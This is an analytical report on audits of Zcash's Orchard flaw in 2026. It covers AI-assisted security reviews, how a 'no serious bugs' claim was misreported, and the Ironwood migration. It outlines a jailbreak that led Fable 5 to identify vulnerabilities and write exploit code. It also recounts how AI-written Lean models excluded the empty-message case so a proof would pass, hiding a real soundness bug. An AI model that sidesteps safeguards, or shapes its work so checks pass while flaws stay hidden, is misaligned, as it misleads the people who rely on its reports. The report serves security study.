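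Others changed the claim. The crypto.news article says Wilcox reported that the review found no other serious bugs "in the network", which would normally include the node software that miners and exchanges run. Wilcox had written "protocol". MEXC's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reports No New 'Serious' Zcash Bugs*, another republished article, opens by reporting no serious vulnerabilities in Zcash's "core protocol". This adds "core" to Wilcox's wording and omits "more", without which a reader could miss that Zcash had just had a very serious vulnerability. The article later quotes the phrase correctly. LeoDex's *Anthropic's Mythos AI finds no serious bugs in Zcash after forgery fix* omits "protocol" from its headline, so the result appears to apply to Zcash as a whole.

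Some accounts treated a search that found nothing as certification that Zcash was secure. An article on the cryptocurrency exchange Binance's website called the result an "all-clear" and said the Orchard flaw had been caught, patched and "independently verified" within about two weeks. Wilcox didn't say that Mythos had examined the repaired circuit, though it may well have, since the circuit was live by the time of the audit. MEXC's article on the prompts called the result a "clean bill of health" and the audit "a de facto external validation". The same article reports that a firm working with Shielded Labs had written the prompts, so the validation was less external than the article suggests.

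Yellow made the strongest claim about the flaw's history, stating as fact that no funds had gone missing and that the network had created no extra coins. Nobody can know that, and the Mythos audit was a search for new bugs that did not investigate whether anyone had used the old one.

These articles add little evidence of a clean audit beyond Wilcox's post, because their accounts of the result come from him, as far as they can be traced.

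### The suspension of Mythos 5 on the same day

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a US export control directive barring all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The ban included people inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they used the models, so it disabled both for all customers.

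The two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, were three days old. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model. Fable 5 was the public version and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was released only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic later wrote that the government had seen a report by Amazon researchers, who had used prompts to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

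Anthropic complied but objected. It argued that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop almost all releases by leading AI companies. It then tested whether other models could do what the Amazon report described. Several weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic was testing its own product, but it was right to test whether the jailbreak gave an attacker anything new.

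The technique in dispute, which Anthropic described as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, was close to what Shielded Labs had wanted for Zcash. Defenders and attackers both start by looking for flaws, so a safeguard that blocks one will often block the other. Anthropic had deliberately set Fable 5's safeguards to refuse many harmless security requests, and those requests went to Opus 4.8 instead. Both before and after the suspension, a member of the public auditing Zcash in June would therefore mostly have used Opus 4.8, the model that found the Orchard flaw.

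Access returned in stages:

- On 26 June, the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations.
- On 30 June, it lifted the export controls on both models.
- On 1 July, Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 19 days after the directive.

In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also led to more refusals of harmless coding requests. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, as Fortune (2026) reported. On 30 June, Anthropic was still working with the government to bring back the wider group of Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

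Nothing public connects the directive with the Zcash audit, and Anthropic doesn't mention Zcash in either statement. The directive didn't affect Anthropic's other models, so if the company had used Mythos Preview, it could presumably have kept using it. Wilcox announced a result and gave no hint that the search had been interrupted, so the suspension probably didn't cut the audit short.

It isn't certain whether Wilcox's post or the directive to Anthropic came first that day. Bitcoinist's copy of the post is dated Friday 12 June, but crypto.news and MEXC's second article both date it to Saturday 13 June. He probably posted late on Friday in North America, when it was already Saturday further east. If the two outlets were using UTC, he posted after 8 p.m. Eastern time, more than two and a half hours after the directive reached Anthropic.

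### The price of ZEC around the announcement

ZEC had been recovering before the audit result came out, and reached $478.70 on 9 June, according to crypto.news. It was around $438 on 12 June, then about $410, and about $415 when MEXC published its article on the prompts the next day, according to that article. Crypto.news reported about $417 on 13 June. Both 13 June figures are around 5% below $438.

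MEXC's headline credited the audit with "bolstering recovery", while Crypto.news attributed the decline in ZEC's price to investors avoiding risky assets as tension grew between the United States and Iran. Neither explanation is well supported. The articles don't give the hour of Wilcox's post or of most of the prices, so it's unclear whether ZEC was rising or falling when traders first saw the news.

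The audit couldn't confirm that there was no significant counterfeit supply of ZEC. THORChain, a service for exchanging coins between different networks, had postponed its plan to support ZEC until Zcash could confirm this.

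## The Least Authority audit that ended on 29 May

While Hornby was searching Zcash for flaws on behalf of Shielded Labs, the security firm Least Authority was using AI agents to audit much of the same code. Its client was Zcash Community Grants, a committee that pays for work on Zcash out of newly mined coins. The firm described the project in a June blog post, *AI-Assisted Security Auditing in the Zcash Ecosystem*. Least Authority sent its final reports on 29 May. Hornby found the Orchard flaw that evening, in code the firm's audit had covered.

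Least Authority had already reviewed OrchardZSA, a proposed extension of Orchard, for the same client. Its *Security Audit Report* (2025) lists the halo2_gadgets library among the code it examined. But the auditors were reviewing proposed changes to that library, so they had no particular reason to recheck the old multiplication code that turned out to be faulty.

### How the audit worked

The audit covered five code repositories:

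- zebra, the Zcash Foundation's node software
- zcash, which holds the older node software, zcashd
- librustzcash, a set of libraries that wallets and other Zcash software share
- orchard, which contains the Orchard circuit
- halo2, which contains the proof system and the halo2_gadgets library of reusable circuit parts

The firm looked for almost anything that could do serious damage, from stolen wallet keys to attacks that crash nodes. It paid particular attention to forged signatures and the soundness of the proof system.

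The audit took seven weeks and ended on 29 May, so it began around 10 April. This fits Least Authority's monthly reports, *Zcash Ecosystem Security Lead* (2026), which list the AI project among the firm's new work for April. The firm spent about two weeks building a toolkit, then two to three weeks collecting leads with Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT 5.4. People spent the last three weeks checking the leads and writing the reports, which was at least as long as the agents had taken to collect the leads.

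The agents searched in three ways, each narrower than the last. First, the auditors gave them a whole repository and told them to find one concrete lead, backed by evidence, that nobody had recorded yet. The auditors then added a threat model for each project, describing who might attack it and how, based on its documentation, past vulnerabilities and reported problems. Finally, they gave the agents specific attack scenarios and directed them to selected parts of the code. Some projects also had their own search strategies.

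Every lead went into a shared table, with a description, the relevant lines of code, a sketch of an exploit and a suggested repair. The system stopped agents from reporting anything already in the table. Without that rule, agents that each had to find one lead would probably have kept reporting the most obvious one. But if an agent had explained a real flaw badly and an auditor had rejected the lead, the rule might have led later agents to pass over the same flaw.

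The auditors first checked whether anyone had already reported or fixed the problem. They then tried to reproduce it using existing test data, new inputs designed to break the code, or a working exploit. AI helped with this stage too, but an experienced auditor read the lead, the code and the model's evidence before accepting anything.

### What the firm confirmed

Least Authority confirmed 47 issues:

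| Repository | High | Medium | Low | Informational | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zebra | 5 | 8 | 1 | 3 | 17 |
| zcash | 0 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 10 |
| librustzcash | 0 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| orchard | 0 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 11 |
| halo2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 17 | 12 | 12 | 47 |

More than half of the issues, and five of the six rated high, were in the two node programs. A node accepts data from strangers, which gives an attacker many ways to attack it, and a crash is easy to demonstrate. A missing equation in a circuit is harder to demonstrate, because someone has to build a dishonest prover and get a false proof past the check. The low count for halo2 could therefore mean that the code was good, or that the agents were worse at finding this kind of bug.

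The firm rejected "a significant amount" of duplicates and false positives, and lists both as areas to improve, but hasn't published how many there were. The 47 real issues could have come from 60 leads, which would make the agents very accurate, or from 2,000, which would mean the auditors did most of the sorting of real flaws from false ones.

During the project, the firm also sent selected Zcash developers interim reports over Signal, an encrypted messaging app, with the findings it thought would do the most harm. The developers were already handling two of these as private security advisories, so someone else had apparently found those bugs first. This is some evidence that the agents were finding bugs that mattered, but attackers could have found them too, since the code was public.

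### Whether it found the Orchard flaw

The audit probably missed the Orchard flaw, but the public evidence is inconclusive. The final reports don't appear to be public as of early December 2026, and the June post gives the number of issues but doesn't describe them.

The numbers alone don't rule out that the firm found the flaw. The faulty multiplication was in halo2_gadgets, part of the halo2 repository, and the firm rated one of its two halo2 issues high. The firm could also have listed the flaw under orchard, whose circuit used the faulty multiplication.

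Even one of the four medium issues in orchard could in principle be the flaw that let people forge money, although OSV's advisory rates that flaw critical and Least Authority rated nothing critical. The firm based its ratings on a method from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance. The method combines the harm a flaw could do with the likelihood that someone will exploit it. Under the standard version, a high-impact flaw is rated critical if the likelihood is high, high if it is medium, and medium if it is low. Experts had overlooked the Orchard flaw for four years, so an auditor could have argued for a low likelihood.

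The timing of the repair is the best reason to think the audit missed the flaw. One interim report covered librustzcash, halo2 and orchard together. If it had described a way to forge coins, the developers would presumably have started an emergency repair at once. They started only after Hornby wrote to them on the night of 29 May.

It's hard to believe that experienced auditors would have later confirmed a flaw that allowed undetectable counterfeiting and held it back for the scheduled final reports. Least Authority is a German company, and if its date of 29 May is in German time, the reports went out by 4 p.m. Mountain time, about two hours before one of Hornby's agents flagged the flaw. If the reports had included the flaw, the developers would then have heard of it from Least Authority first, but ZODL's account credits Hornby.

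The firm's own post also suggests that the audit missed the Orchard flaw. The post never mentions the flaw, and in it the firm wrote, with apparent regret, that it had no chance to use Opus 4.8, which came out the day before delivery. If the firm had caught the worst known bug in Zcash with an older model, it would have had little reason to write that and a strong commercial reason to mention the bug. BlockSec also stated in its analysis that earlier audits with older models had missed the flaw, although it may not have seen these reports.

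Another possibility is that an agent noticed the missing equation and the auditors confirmed it without realising how much damage it allowed. The developers who received the final reports could check by reading the 13 entries for halo2 and orchard.

### Why it might have missed the flaw

If the audit missed the flaw, its scope can't fully explain why, because the faulty library was in one of the five repositories and soundness was one of the firm's stated priorities. However, the firm wrote of the soundness of "the underlying proof system", and the Orchard flaw was in a circuit component built on top of that system. If the prompts used the same wording, agents may have focused on the proof system itself, which worked correctly.

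**The models were older.** Least Authority suggests this reason when it recommends repeating such audits whenever a new model comes out. Opus 4.8 came out one day before the audit was delivered, too late for the search for leads, which had ended around 8 May, nearly three weeks before the release. Hornby's quick success with the new model supports this explanation.

There is also evidence that older models could find difficult bugs if someone steered them well. *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), published by APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, describes a harness that reproduced finds from more advanced models using Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and GLM 5.1, a model anyone can download. The harness also found new vulnerabilities. A bug is easier to find when it is already known to exist, but this can't explain the new ones. The comparison with Zcash is loose,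 though, because the best-known reproduced bugs are memory errors in ordinary software, and models have been trained on far more ordinary software than circuits.

In a closer case, zkSecurity's AI auditor found a critical soundness bug in a library for OpenVM, a system for proving that a program ran correctly. The library accepted a value from the prover without checking it properly, a flaw similar to the one in Orchard. Chaliasos and Pham write that the firm had scanned OpenVM with Opus 4.6 and Codex 5.3, and again with Opus 4.7 and Codex 5.4 as soon as those came out. This suggests that models of the generation Least Authority used could find such bugs, at least in some code.

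Least Authority's search was broad. Its agents had two to three weeks to cover five repositories, whereas Wilcox and colleagues describe Hornby's review as highly targeted at the Orchard circuit. zkSecurity reported that in its early experiments, too much code confused a model, which would sometimes find a known bug once the firm gave it only the relevant parts. Those experiments used earlier models, and the effect may have weakened since. Least Authority also narrowed its search in the last stage, so breadth explains the miss only if the selected areas left out the multiplication or the agents spent too little time on it. Least Authority seems to think breadth mattered, because it suggests that future audits concentrate on the most critical components.

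**The prompts may have steered agents away from the bug.** This is mostly guesswork, because neither Hornby's prompts nor Least Authority's are public. Asking for a concrete lead with evidence helps reduce false alarms, but it may favour bugs that are easy to demonstrate, such as crashes, over a missing equation whose effects appear only when a prover lies.

Least Authority may have made too few runs. Even Opus 4.8 reportedly found the Orchard flaw in only about a quarter of its runs. If Opus 4.7 would find it in one run out of 20, ten independent runs would have about a 40% chance of finding it at least once, and 50 runs about a 92% chance. Least Authority hasn't published how many runs it made on halo2, so outsiders can't tell a weak model from a short search.

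Using two models may have helped a little. Cloudflare, a company that protects and speeds up websites, found that different models each caught a different share of the bugs in the same code. But a third model might also have found something that Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.4 both missed.

The auditors rejected many leads, and the flaw may have been among them, perhaps with an exploit sketch that didn't work. Least Authority could check this in its table. If the flaw is there, the agents found it and the human auditors wrongly rejected it.

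The evidence rules out scope but isn't enough to choose among the other explanations, because Hornby's successful search differed from the firm's in the model, the harness, the prompts, the breadth and the person running it. The model still seems the most plausible single cause.

Least Authority could test this fairly easily. Its toolkit works with different models, so the firm could run Opus 4.8 on the unrepaired code with everything else unchanged, then run Opus 4.7 on the Orchard circuit and halo2_gadgets alone. The agents would need to work without internet access because the flaw is now public. The firm writes that, with more time, it would have liked to measure how well the method works at different degrees of scope and focus, which the second run would help test.

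### What the firm published, compared with the Mythos audit

Least Authority has published far more about its audit than anyone has about the Mythos audit. It named the models it used and the repositories it reviewed, explained how it divided the time and who checked the leads, counted the confirmed issues by severity, and listed weaknesses in its own work. Wilcox's post about the Mythos audit, as Bitcoinist reproduced it, names the client, the model line and the company that ran the audit, and gives the result in one sentence.

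Least Authority's post shows that the firm finished searching before Opus 4.8 existed and had to divide its attention among five repositories, so readers deciding how far to rely on the audit can give its results less weight. People outside the Mythos audit can't make a similar adjustment because they don't know its scope or how much effort went into it.

Least Authority's post also leaves out the exact code versions, the prompts, the number of runs and the cost. The firm's 2025 report on OrchardZSA listed the exact revisions under review, so the private reports may do the same. Withholding descriptions of the issues was sensible while developers were still repairing them, but there is less reason to do so as more of them are repaired.

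The firm gave selected developers its reports and access to the toolkit, which it plans to release publicly. They can examine how the agents searched and compare the confirmed issues with bugs that people found later. Neither Anthropic nor Shielded Labs has said whether any outside developer can do the same with Mythos's output.

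## The zkSecurity review of the repaired code

On Monday 8 June 2026, five days after the hard fork reopened Orchard, two consultants from zkSecurity began a one-week review of the corrected code for the Tachyon Foundation. If they worked Monday to Friday, they finished on the day Wilcox announced the Mythos result. They found no issue affecting the security of Orchard as deployed, which is similar to what Wilcox reported. But zkSecurity also published a report, dated 14 July, with the code versions, the parts its staff examined, everything they found and several reasons for caution about the result.

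### What the consultants covered

The review covered version 0.14.0 of the orchard code and version 0.5.0 of halo2_gadgets, the library that had contained the Orchard flaw. OSV lists these as the first repaired versions, so the consultants examined the corrected circuit. Nobody has said which version Mythos examined.

They focused on the Action circuit. An Action both spends one note and creates another, so outsiders can't count the two separately as they could in Sapling. Most of the circuit's logic is in one file of 1,289 lines. *The Orchard Action Circuit*, an online guide for developers, warns that anyone who changes this file without understanding it "will produce a soundness bug".

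The consultants also looked at the reusable parts used to build the circuit, the code that checks proofs, and the code that reads keys and assembles transactions. The review covered every layer where a forged Orchard proof could get through, but not node software such as Zebra, which enforces the turnstile.

The review took two people one week, or about ten working days in total, and they spent a substantial part of that time on a formal proof of the circuit. zkSecurity wrote that it concentrated on the riskiest areas and that a part with no findings might still contain bugs. The review's value depends heavily on the proof because little time was left for reading code.

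### The four findings

| Finding | Severity | Flagged by zkao | Effect on Zcash |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hash circuit accepts wrong results for an empty message | Medium | Yes | None, because Orchard never hashes an empty message |
| Two multiplications given the same secret number can use different ones | Low | Yes | None, because Orchard doesn't need them to match |
| The checks offered to transaction signers ignore the encrypted part of a payment | Low | No | A user could approve a payment that the recipient can't spend |
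| A low-level proof check accepts extra bytes after the proof | Informational | No | None where other code checks the proof's length |

zkSecurity uses "medium" for findings that are usually serious but less harmful, or harder to exploit, than high-severity ones. "Low" usually means that an attack would need a contrived situation, if it is possible at all. The medium rating may look odd for a bug that can't hurt Zcash, but other projects can use the same library.

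That bug is in the circuit for Sinsemilla, a hash function that turns a message into a short fingerprint. Sinsemilla starts at a fixed point on an elliptic curve and moves to a new point for each piece of the message. The last point is the result, so an empty message should give the starting point.

The circuit's equations tie each new point to the previous one only while there is a piece to process, so they never apply when there are no pieces. A point has two coordinates, and the one equation that still applies to the second also contains other values the prover can choose. A dishonest prover can therefore pick that coordinate freely. zkSecurity wrote a demonstration in which the real code accepted the wrong point.

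Orchard always hashes messages of a fixed, nonzero length, so it never hashes an empty one. zkSecurity suggested either rejecting empty messages or adding the missing constraint in the code for the empty case. Neither repair would change the equations in Orchard's circuit, so Zcash could adopt either without another hard fork.

The second finding is even closer to the Orchard flaw. A developer can give one secret number to two multiplications and reasonably assume that both will use it, but no equation requires them to. In the firm's demonstration, one multiplication used 5 and the other used 11, and the circuit accepted both. Orchard only needs to show that the spender knows some number that gives the right result, so the missing equation does no harm there.

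zkSecurity had earlier found another flaw that fit this pattern. *Uncovering the Query Collision Bug in Halo2* describes a soundness flaw in the proof system itself, which was present in Zcash's version and others but affected no known circuit in use. Such flaws are harmless only until someone builds something that depends on the broken case. The report on Orchard warns that a future change could silently break an assumption that soundness depends on. This was a practical concern because Zcash's developers were working on Ironwood that summer.

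The third finding concerns Zcash's format for unfinished transactions, which lets one program prepare a payment and another sign it. The signer can check that the recipient and amount match the new note, but the library had no function for checking the payment's encrypted message, which the recipient's wallet needs to find and spend the note. A malicious program could prepare a payment that looked correct to the signer but contained a useless message, which would in effect destroy the coins.

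zkSecurity could still report no issue with the deployed protocol, because nodes don't require the message to be readable. Wilcox's announcement also referred to "the Zcash protocol". If Mythos had found the same problem, he could have left it out without writing anything false.

The AI scanner, zkao, flagged both circuit findings and neither of the others. This makes it less likely that AI tools are generally bad at spotting missing equations, which could have explained why Least Authority's agents produced only two confirmed issues in the halo2 repository. The report doesn't name the models behind the scanner, give the number of false alarms, or say whether the consultants would have found the two problems anyway.

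### The component the client left out

The halo2_gadgets library also contains a circuit for SHA-256, a standard hash function. The Tachyon Foundation told zkSecurity to leave this circuit out of the review, along with other parts that Orchard doesn't use. zkSecurity therefore made no claim about whether the circuit was correct, but said it was "known to contain serious soundness issues".

This was a sensible use of a short review, because a bug in the SHA-256 circuit can't create false ZEC in Orchard and the library's developers had already marked the component as unfinished. Docs.rs' *Crate halo2_gadgets* shows that a programmer has to enable a feature called "unstable-sha256-gadget" to use it. Someone who did so in another project could still build a circuit that accepts false statements.

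An auditor could therefore truthfully report no serious bugs in Orchard but serious bugs in the library it is built on, after one week's work on a single version of the code. Readers of the zkSecurity report can tell which statement applies because the firm published the exclusion. If Anthropic ran Mythos over the whole halo2 repository, the model may well have flagged the SHA-256 circuit, and someone would have had to decide whether that was a bug "in the Zcash protocol". Nothing in Wilcox's announcement suggests that anyone made such a decision.

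The component could also account for the one high-severity issue that Least Authority confirmed in halo2. This is only a guess, since the firm hasn't described the issue, but its audit covered the whole repository.

### What the firm proved about the circuit

zkSecurity called its formal proof the most significant outcome of the audit. The proof uses Clean, the firm's own system for writing circuits inside Lean. As zkSecurity's *Introducing clean, a formal verification DSL for ZK circuits in Lean4* explains, a developer uses it to define a circuit, state the properties it should have and prove that it has them.

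The consultants modelled the Action circuit and every component it depends on, and proved soundness and completeness. Soundness here means that any set of secret values satisfying the model's equations describes an Action that the written specification allows.

Lean lets authors leave a gap in a proof by writing "sorry" in place of the missing step. The finished proof has no such gaps, but it contains one axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. The axiom gives the number of points on the elliptic curve Orchard uses. This assumption is reasonable because mathematicians know how to calculate the number, and Zcash's developers have done so with ordinary software, but Lean's mathematical library lacks the algorithm needed to prove it.

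The theorem concerns a model of the circuit, and zkSecurity admitted two weaknesses in the link between that model and Zcash.

More importantly, no tool connects the model to the Rust code that Zcash runs, which is in the orchard and halo2 repositories. The firm translated the circuit by hand with help from AI. It told the AI to follow the source closely but had no way to enforce this, and wrote that it could accidentally have verified a different circuit.

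Halo2 and Clean differ in ways that made exact copying harder. A Halo2 circuit is a large table of numbers, and each equation applies only in the rows where a developer has switched it on. Clean uses a plain list of equations with no table, so a translator has to work out where each equation applies and write it in another form. If the real code failed to switch on an equation in one row, the translator might miss the omission and include the equation anyway. The firm's report lists missed switches as a recurring danger in Halo2.

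The second weakness is that people hadn't written or reviewed all the specifications, which are the statements to be proved. The firm's staff reviewed and co-wrote the specification for the Action circuit as a whole, but not all of those for its components. According to an outline left in the report's source text, a language model wrote even the top-level specification, and a handwritten one was still to come. The outline may be older than the final version.

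### How the AI-written model avoided a real bug

The empty-message bug shows what can happen when an AI has to make a proof succeed. The Sinsemilla circuit isn't sound for an empty message, so it can't be proved sound in that case. When the language models translated the circuit into Clean, they required every message to have length n + 1. In Lean, n can't be negative, so every message had at least one piece and the proof went through.

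The proof is correct, and Orchard uses only messages that meet the condition. But the models had excluded the one case in which the component was broken. Lean accepted the proof, so a reader could have learned of the bug only by noticing the significance of "+ 1" in the code. zkSecurity cited this as evidence that its method could hide soundness bugs.

This kind of workaround is fairly safe for the Action circuit itself, because if a model narrows what a component accepts, the larger circuit has to stay within the new limit. If Orchard had hashed an empty message, the parts of the translated Action circuit would not have fit together, and the consultants would have had to deal with the problem.

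A model could also get past a failed proof by adding an equation that the Rust code doesn't contain, as in the earlier toy example. In a proof about the unrepaired Orchard circuit, such an equation could have hidden the flaw that Hornby found. A careful person comparing the equations with the Rust code might notice the addition, but Lean would not detect it.

The firm nevertheless believed that its process would have exposed any soundness gap in the full circuit "with very high probability". This may be right, because proving a theorem requires accounting for every value, and the translators were told not to invent equations. But the estimate is the firm's judgement of its own work, and the report describes no test of it. The obvious test would have been to repeat the translation on the unrepaired code and see whether the missing equation blocked the proof.

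Least Authority has warned that the risk of overstating the benefits of formal verification grows as more auditors adopt it. zkSecurity mostly avoided this by reporting the gaps alongside the result. It also continued working with the Tachyon Foundation on a version in which software would check that the model matches the Halo2 circuit and people would review each specification. By September, zkSecurity's *Audit Reports* included a report on testing the formal verification of Ironwood.

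### Earlier attempts to verify Orchard

Others had started proving properties of Orchard in Lean before anyone reported the flaw. By early May 2026, a developer known on GitHub as oxarbitrage had published six collections of proofs, described in *Formally Verifying the Zcash Orchard Cryptographic Stack*. The proofs cover the elliptic curves, two hash functions, the signature scheme, the Orchard protocol and some Halo2 components.

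The work included variable-base multiplication, the operation that contained the Orchard flaw. The theorem for this operation states that a procedure of repeated doubling and addition gives the same answer as ordinary multiplication on the curve. This was true even while the real circuit was accepting forgeries. The procedure has a single starting point, whereas the circuit had many copies of that point and no equation tying them to the original. The proof would have needed to model those copies to detect the flaw.

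Another theorem concerns the serial numbers that stop double-spending. *Formally Verifying the Zcash Orchard Cryptographic Stack* presents it as the formal proof that Orchard prevents double-spending. Under the theorem, two notes with the same serial number must have the same commitment (the cryptographic record of a note's contents), assuming the same secret key produced both serial numbers. The circuit was failing to enforce that condition, and a forger using the Orchard flaw would have used a different key for each spend.

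The post's treatment of Sinsemilla has a similar problem. The post gives a formula for the circuit's output and describes the chain from circuit to definition as closed. It makes no exception for an empty message. The formula gives the starting point in that case, but the consultants later got the real circuit to accept a different point.

These proofs were still useful because they checked that much of Orchard's mathematical design works as intended. oxarbitrage also listed the proofs' assumptions in a table of 15 entries, including the security of the hash functions and the mechanism that enforces copy constraints. The post lists "action circuit soundness" among the topics covered, but doesn't describe modeling the full circuit's equations or extracting them from the Rust code. As far as the post shows, the work did not cover the circuit that Zcash ran.

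A second developer, known on GitHub as MavenRain, had proposed to go further, asking Zcash Community Grants for $201,600 over 18 months in a forum post titled *Grant Application*. MavenRain later offered to do only the circuit components in four months for $67,200. One of the five components, a check that a number lies within a certain range, was already finished in 244 lines of Lean. The other four, including the elliptic-curve component that contained the flaw, were still to do.

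MavenRain planned to use Halva, a tool that automatically extracts the equations from a Halo2 circuit into Lean. Nethermind's *Formal Verification of Halo2 Circuits in Lean* (2025) announced the tool in July 2025. According to MavenRain, Nethermind had used it to find a soundness bug in a hash circuit from another project, Scroll, but nobody had yet applied this approach to Zcash's components. If Halva had extracted the equations, a translator could not have added the missing one by mistake, and a correctly stated soundness proof for the multiplication would have failed.

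Axiom, which develops OpenVM, also starts its verification work by deriving the Lean model from production code. This takes more preparation than translating by hand. MavenRain had allowed four months for the components alone, while zkSecurity modelled the whole Action circuit during a short engagement by using AI and accepting a looser connection to the source. Accepting that looser connection was probably a good choice in the week after an emergency repair, since a quick proof with known gaps could still expose another missing equation before anyone exploited it.

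## The Ironwood upgrade and its machine-checked proof

An audit or a proof of the repaired circuit concerns what the network will accept from now on. Neither could show whether someone had forged coins in the four years before the repair, the doubt that had halved the price of ZEC. A false spend in Orchard produced an ordinary new note that would pass every check in the corrected circuit. Even a flawless reading of all of Zcash's code by Mythos couldn't have identified such notes, because any evidence of forgery was in the hidden amounts on the ledger.

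Wilcox and colleagues had acknowledged this on 4 June, when they proposed moving everyone's coins into a new pool through the turnstile, a rule that prevents more ZEC from leaving a pool than publicly entered it. The resulting upgrade, Ironwood, went live on 28 July.

### How Ironwood closed the old pool

Ironwood is nearly a copy of Orchard. It keeps Orchard's keys, proof system and Action structure, according to a June draft of the Zcash Protocol Developers' design documents, which still calls the upgrade NU7. Old addresses continue to work. Paying an Orchard address now creates a note in Ironwood, and the sender doesn't have to do anything differently.

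Ironwood, however, has its own public balance, its own list of used serial numbers and its own commitment tree, which records every note ever created in the pool. To spend a note, a wallet must prove that the note is in the tree. A note forged in Orchard appears only in Orchard's tree, so its holder can't spend it in Ironwood without first withdrawing it through the turnstile.

Developers also restricted what people can do in Orchard. The Block's *Zcash finalizes Ironwood upgrade plan, targets July activation* (2026) reports that Zcash developer Sean Bowe outlined the new rules on X on 8 June. Every transaction publishes the net amount it takes out of Orchard, and nodes now reject any transaction in which that amount is negative, so no new value can enter. The circuit also gained a flag, turned on for Orchard, that disables payments to other people inside a pool.

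Owners can still split an Orchard note and keep the change. Bowe called this a privacy safeguard, presumably because amounts leaving the pool are public. Someone with a note of 1,000 ZEC can withdraw 50 ZEC and reveal only that amount.

The important change was switching off payments within Orchard. The turnstile already limited how much could leave the pool, but people could still pay each other with forged notes inside it, so there was no limit on how much ZEC they could spend. Since the upgrade, holders can only use Orchard notes to move funds out of the pool.

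The new flag also means that Ironwood runs a slightly different circuit from the one zkSecurity reviewed in June.

### Who would bear the loss

Suppose Orchard's public balance is 100 ZEC. Alice owns 50, Ben owns 30 and Carol owns 20. A forger holds notes for another 20, so the notes in the pool add up to 120. Who loses money depends on who withdraws first and whether everyone tries to withdraw.

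| What happens | Orchard's final balance | Who loses money | Is anyone refused? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, Ben and Carol leave, then the forger tries to | 0 | Nobody | Yes, the forger |
| The forger leaves, then Alice and Ben, then Carol tries to | 0 | Carol loses 20 | Yes, Carol |
| The forger leaves, then Alice and Ben; Carol lost her keys years ago | 0 | Nobody, beyond what Carol had already lost | No |
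| Alice, Ben and Carol leave; the forger never tries to | 0 | Nobody | No |

If nodes refused a withdrawal because the balance had run out, everyone would learn that someone had forged coins. But they couldn't tell whether the person withdrawing was the forger or a victim, because nodes can't distinguish Carol's genuine note from a forged one.

Galaxy Research recognised that the order of migration matters and described the process as a queue. The same article says any counterfeit coins are "permanently quarantined", which is true only if the forger migrates last or not at all.

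### What anyone could check from the first day

While Ironwood was still a proposal, Wilcox argued on X and the Zcash forum that the public debate had confused two claims, "No counterfeit coins were created" and "The current supply is sound". He said he was giving priority to the second. Bitcoinist's *Zcash Founder Says Ironwood Will Verify ZEC Supply On Day One* sets out his argument.

He asked readers to imagine two worlds, one where somebody had created an unlimited amount of counterfeit ZEC inside Orchard before the repair and one where nobody had. In both, Orchard's public balance limits how much ZEC can leave, and whatever stays behind can no longer be used to pay anyone. A person running a full node could therefore confirm from the first Ironwood block that no more than about 16 million ZEC was in circulation, the amount that should exist. They wouldn't have to trust a developer or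 an auditor, wait for others to migrate, or guess how a forger would behave.

This is correct, and no more than 100 ZEC gets out in any of the table's four cases. But it holds only if "circulating" excludes the 20 ZEC that Carol's wallet still shows in the second case. Wilcox's guarantee therefore protects people who hold ZEC outside Orchard, including those who have already moved to Ironwood, but does much less for people still waiting to leave.

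The check also relies on node software applying the turnstile correctly. Until April, a bug could have let an attacker disable it.

### Whether the migration can show that nobody forged coins

On 4 June, Wilcox and colleagues hoped the upgrade would also "prove the non-existence of counterfeit Zcash in the Orchard pool". A few days later, Bowe made the weaker claim that the migration would eventually provide evidence that no forgery had taken place. Galaxy Research went further than Bowe, writing that if Orchard emptied without the turnstile flagging any excess, "that would prove the flaw was never used".

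In the last two cases in the table, someone forges 20 ZEC, yet Orchard's balance falls to exactly zero and nodes don't refuse anyone. In the third case, the forger steals from the pool and nobody ever finds out. The fourth is fairly harmless because the forger gains nothing from the coins.

A forger can withdraw as much ZEC as other people have lost the keys to without causing a noticeable shortfall. Nobody knows how much of the ZEC in Orchard is lost. If it was 5% of the roughly 3.66 million ZEC there at activation, a forger could have withdrawn about 183,000 ZEC, worth around $85 million at the time, and every owner who still had their keys could have withdrawn their full balance.

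The pool won't empty anyway, for the same reason. ZODL's *When will the migration to Ironwood be complete?* tells users that the migration will never reach 100%, and that the older pools Sprout and Sapling still hold funds years after newer ones replaced them. ZODL adds, correctly, that an incomplete migration is no sign of forgery. But because the migration won't finish, the test Galaxy had in mind will probably never take place.

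One refused withdrawal would be close to conclusive evidence that someone had forged coins, unless the node software had miscounted. A lack of refusals is almost no evidence against forgery while millions of ZEC remain in the pool, because a forger's withdrawals would have gone through like anyone else's. It would be stronger evidence if the balance fell to a small remainder, but even then it could only rule out forgeries larger than the amount people had lost or abandoned.

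### Objections to the migration

One forum user had objected that a new pool would take a long time to build, and that a fast forger could get fake coins into it first. Wilcox's argument resolves this objection only for the total supply. The forger would still keep the money, and the last people to leave Orchard would bear the loss.

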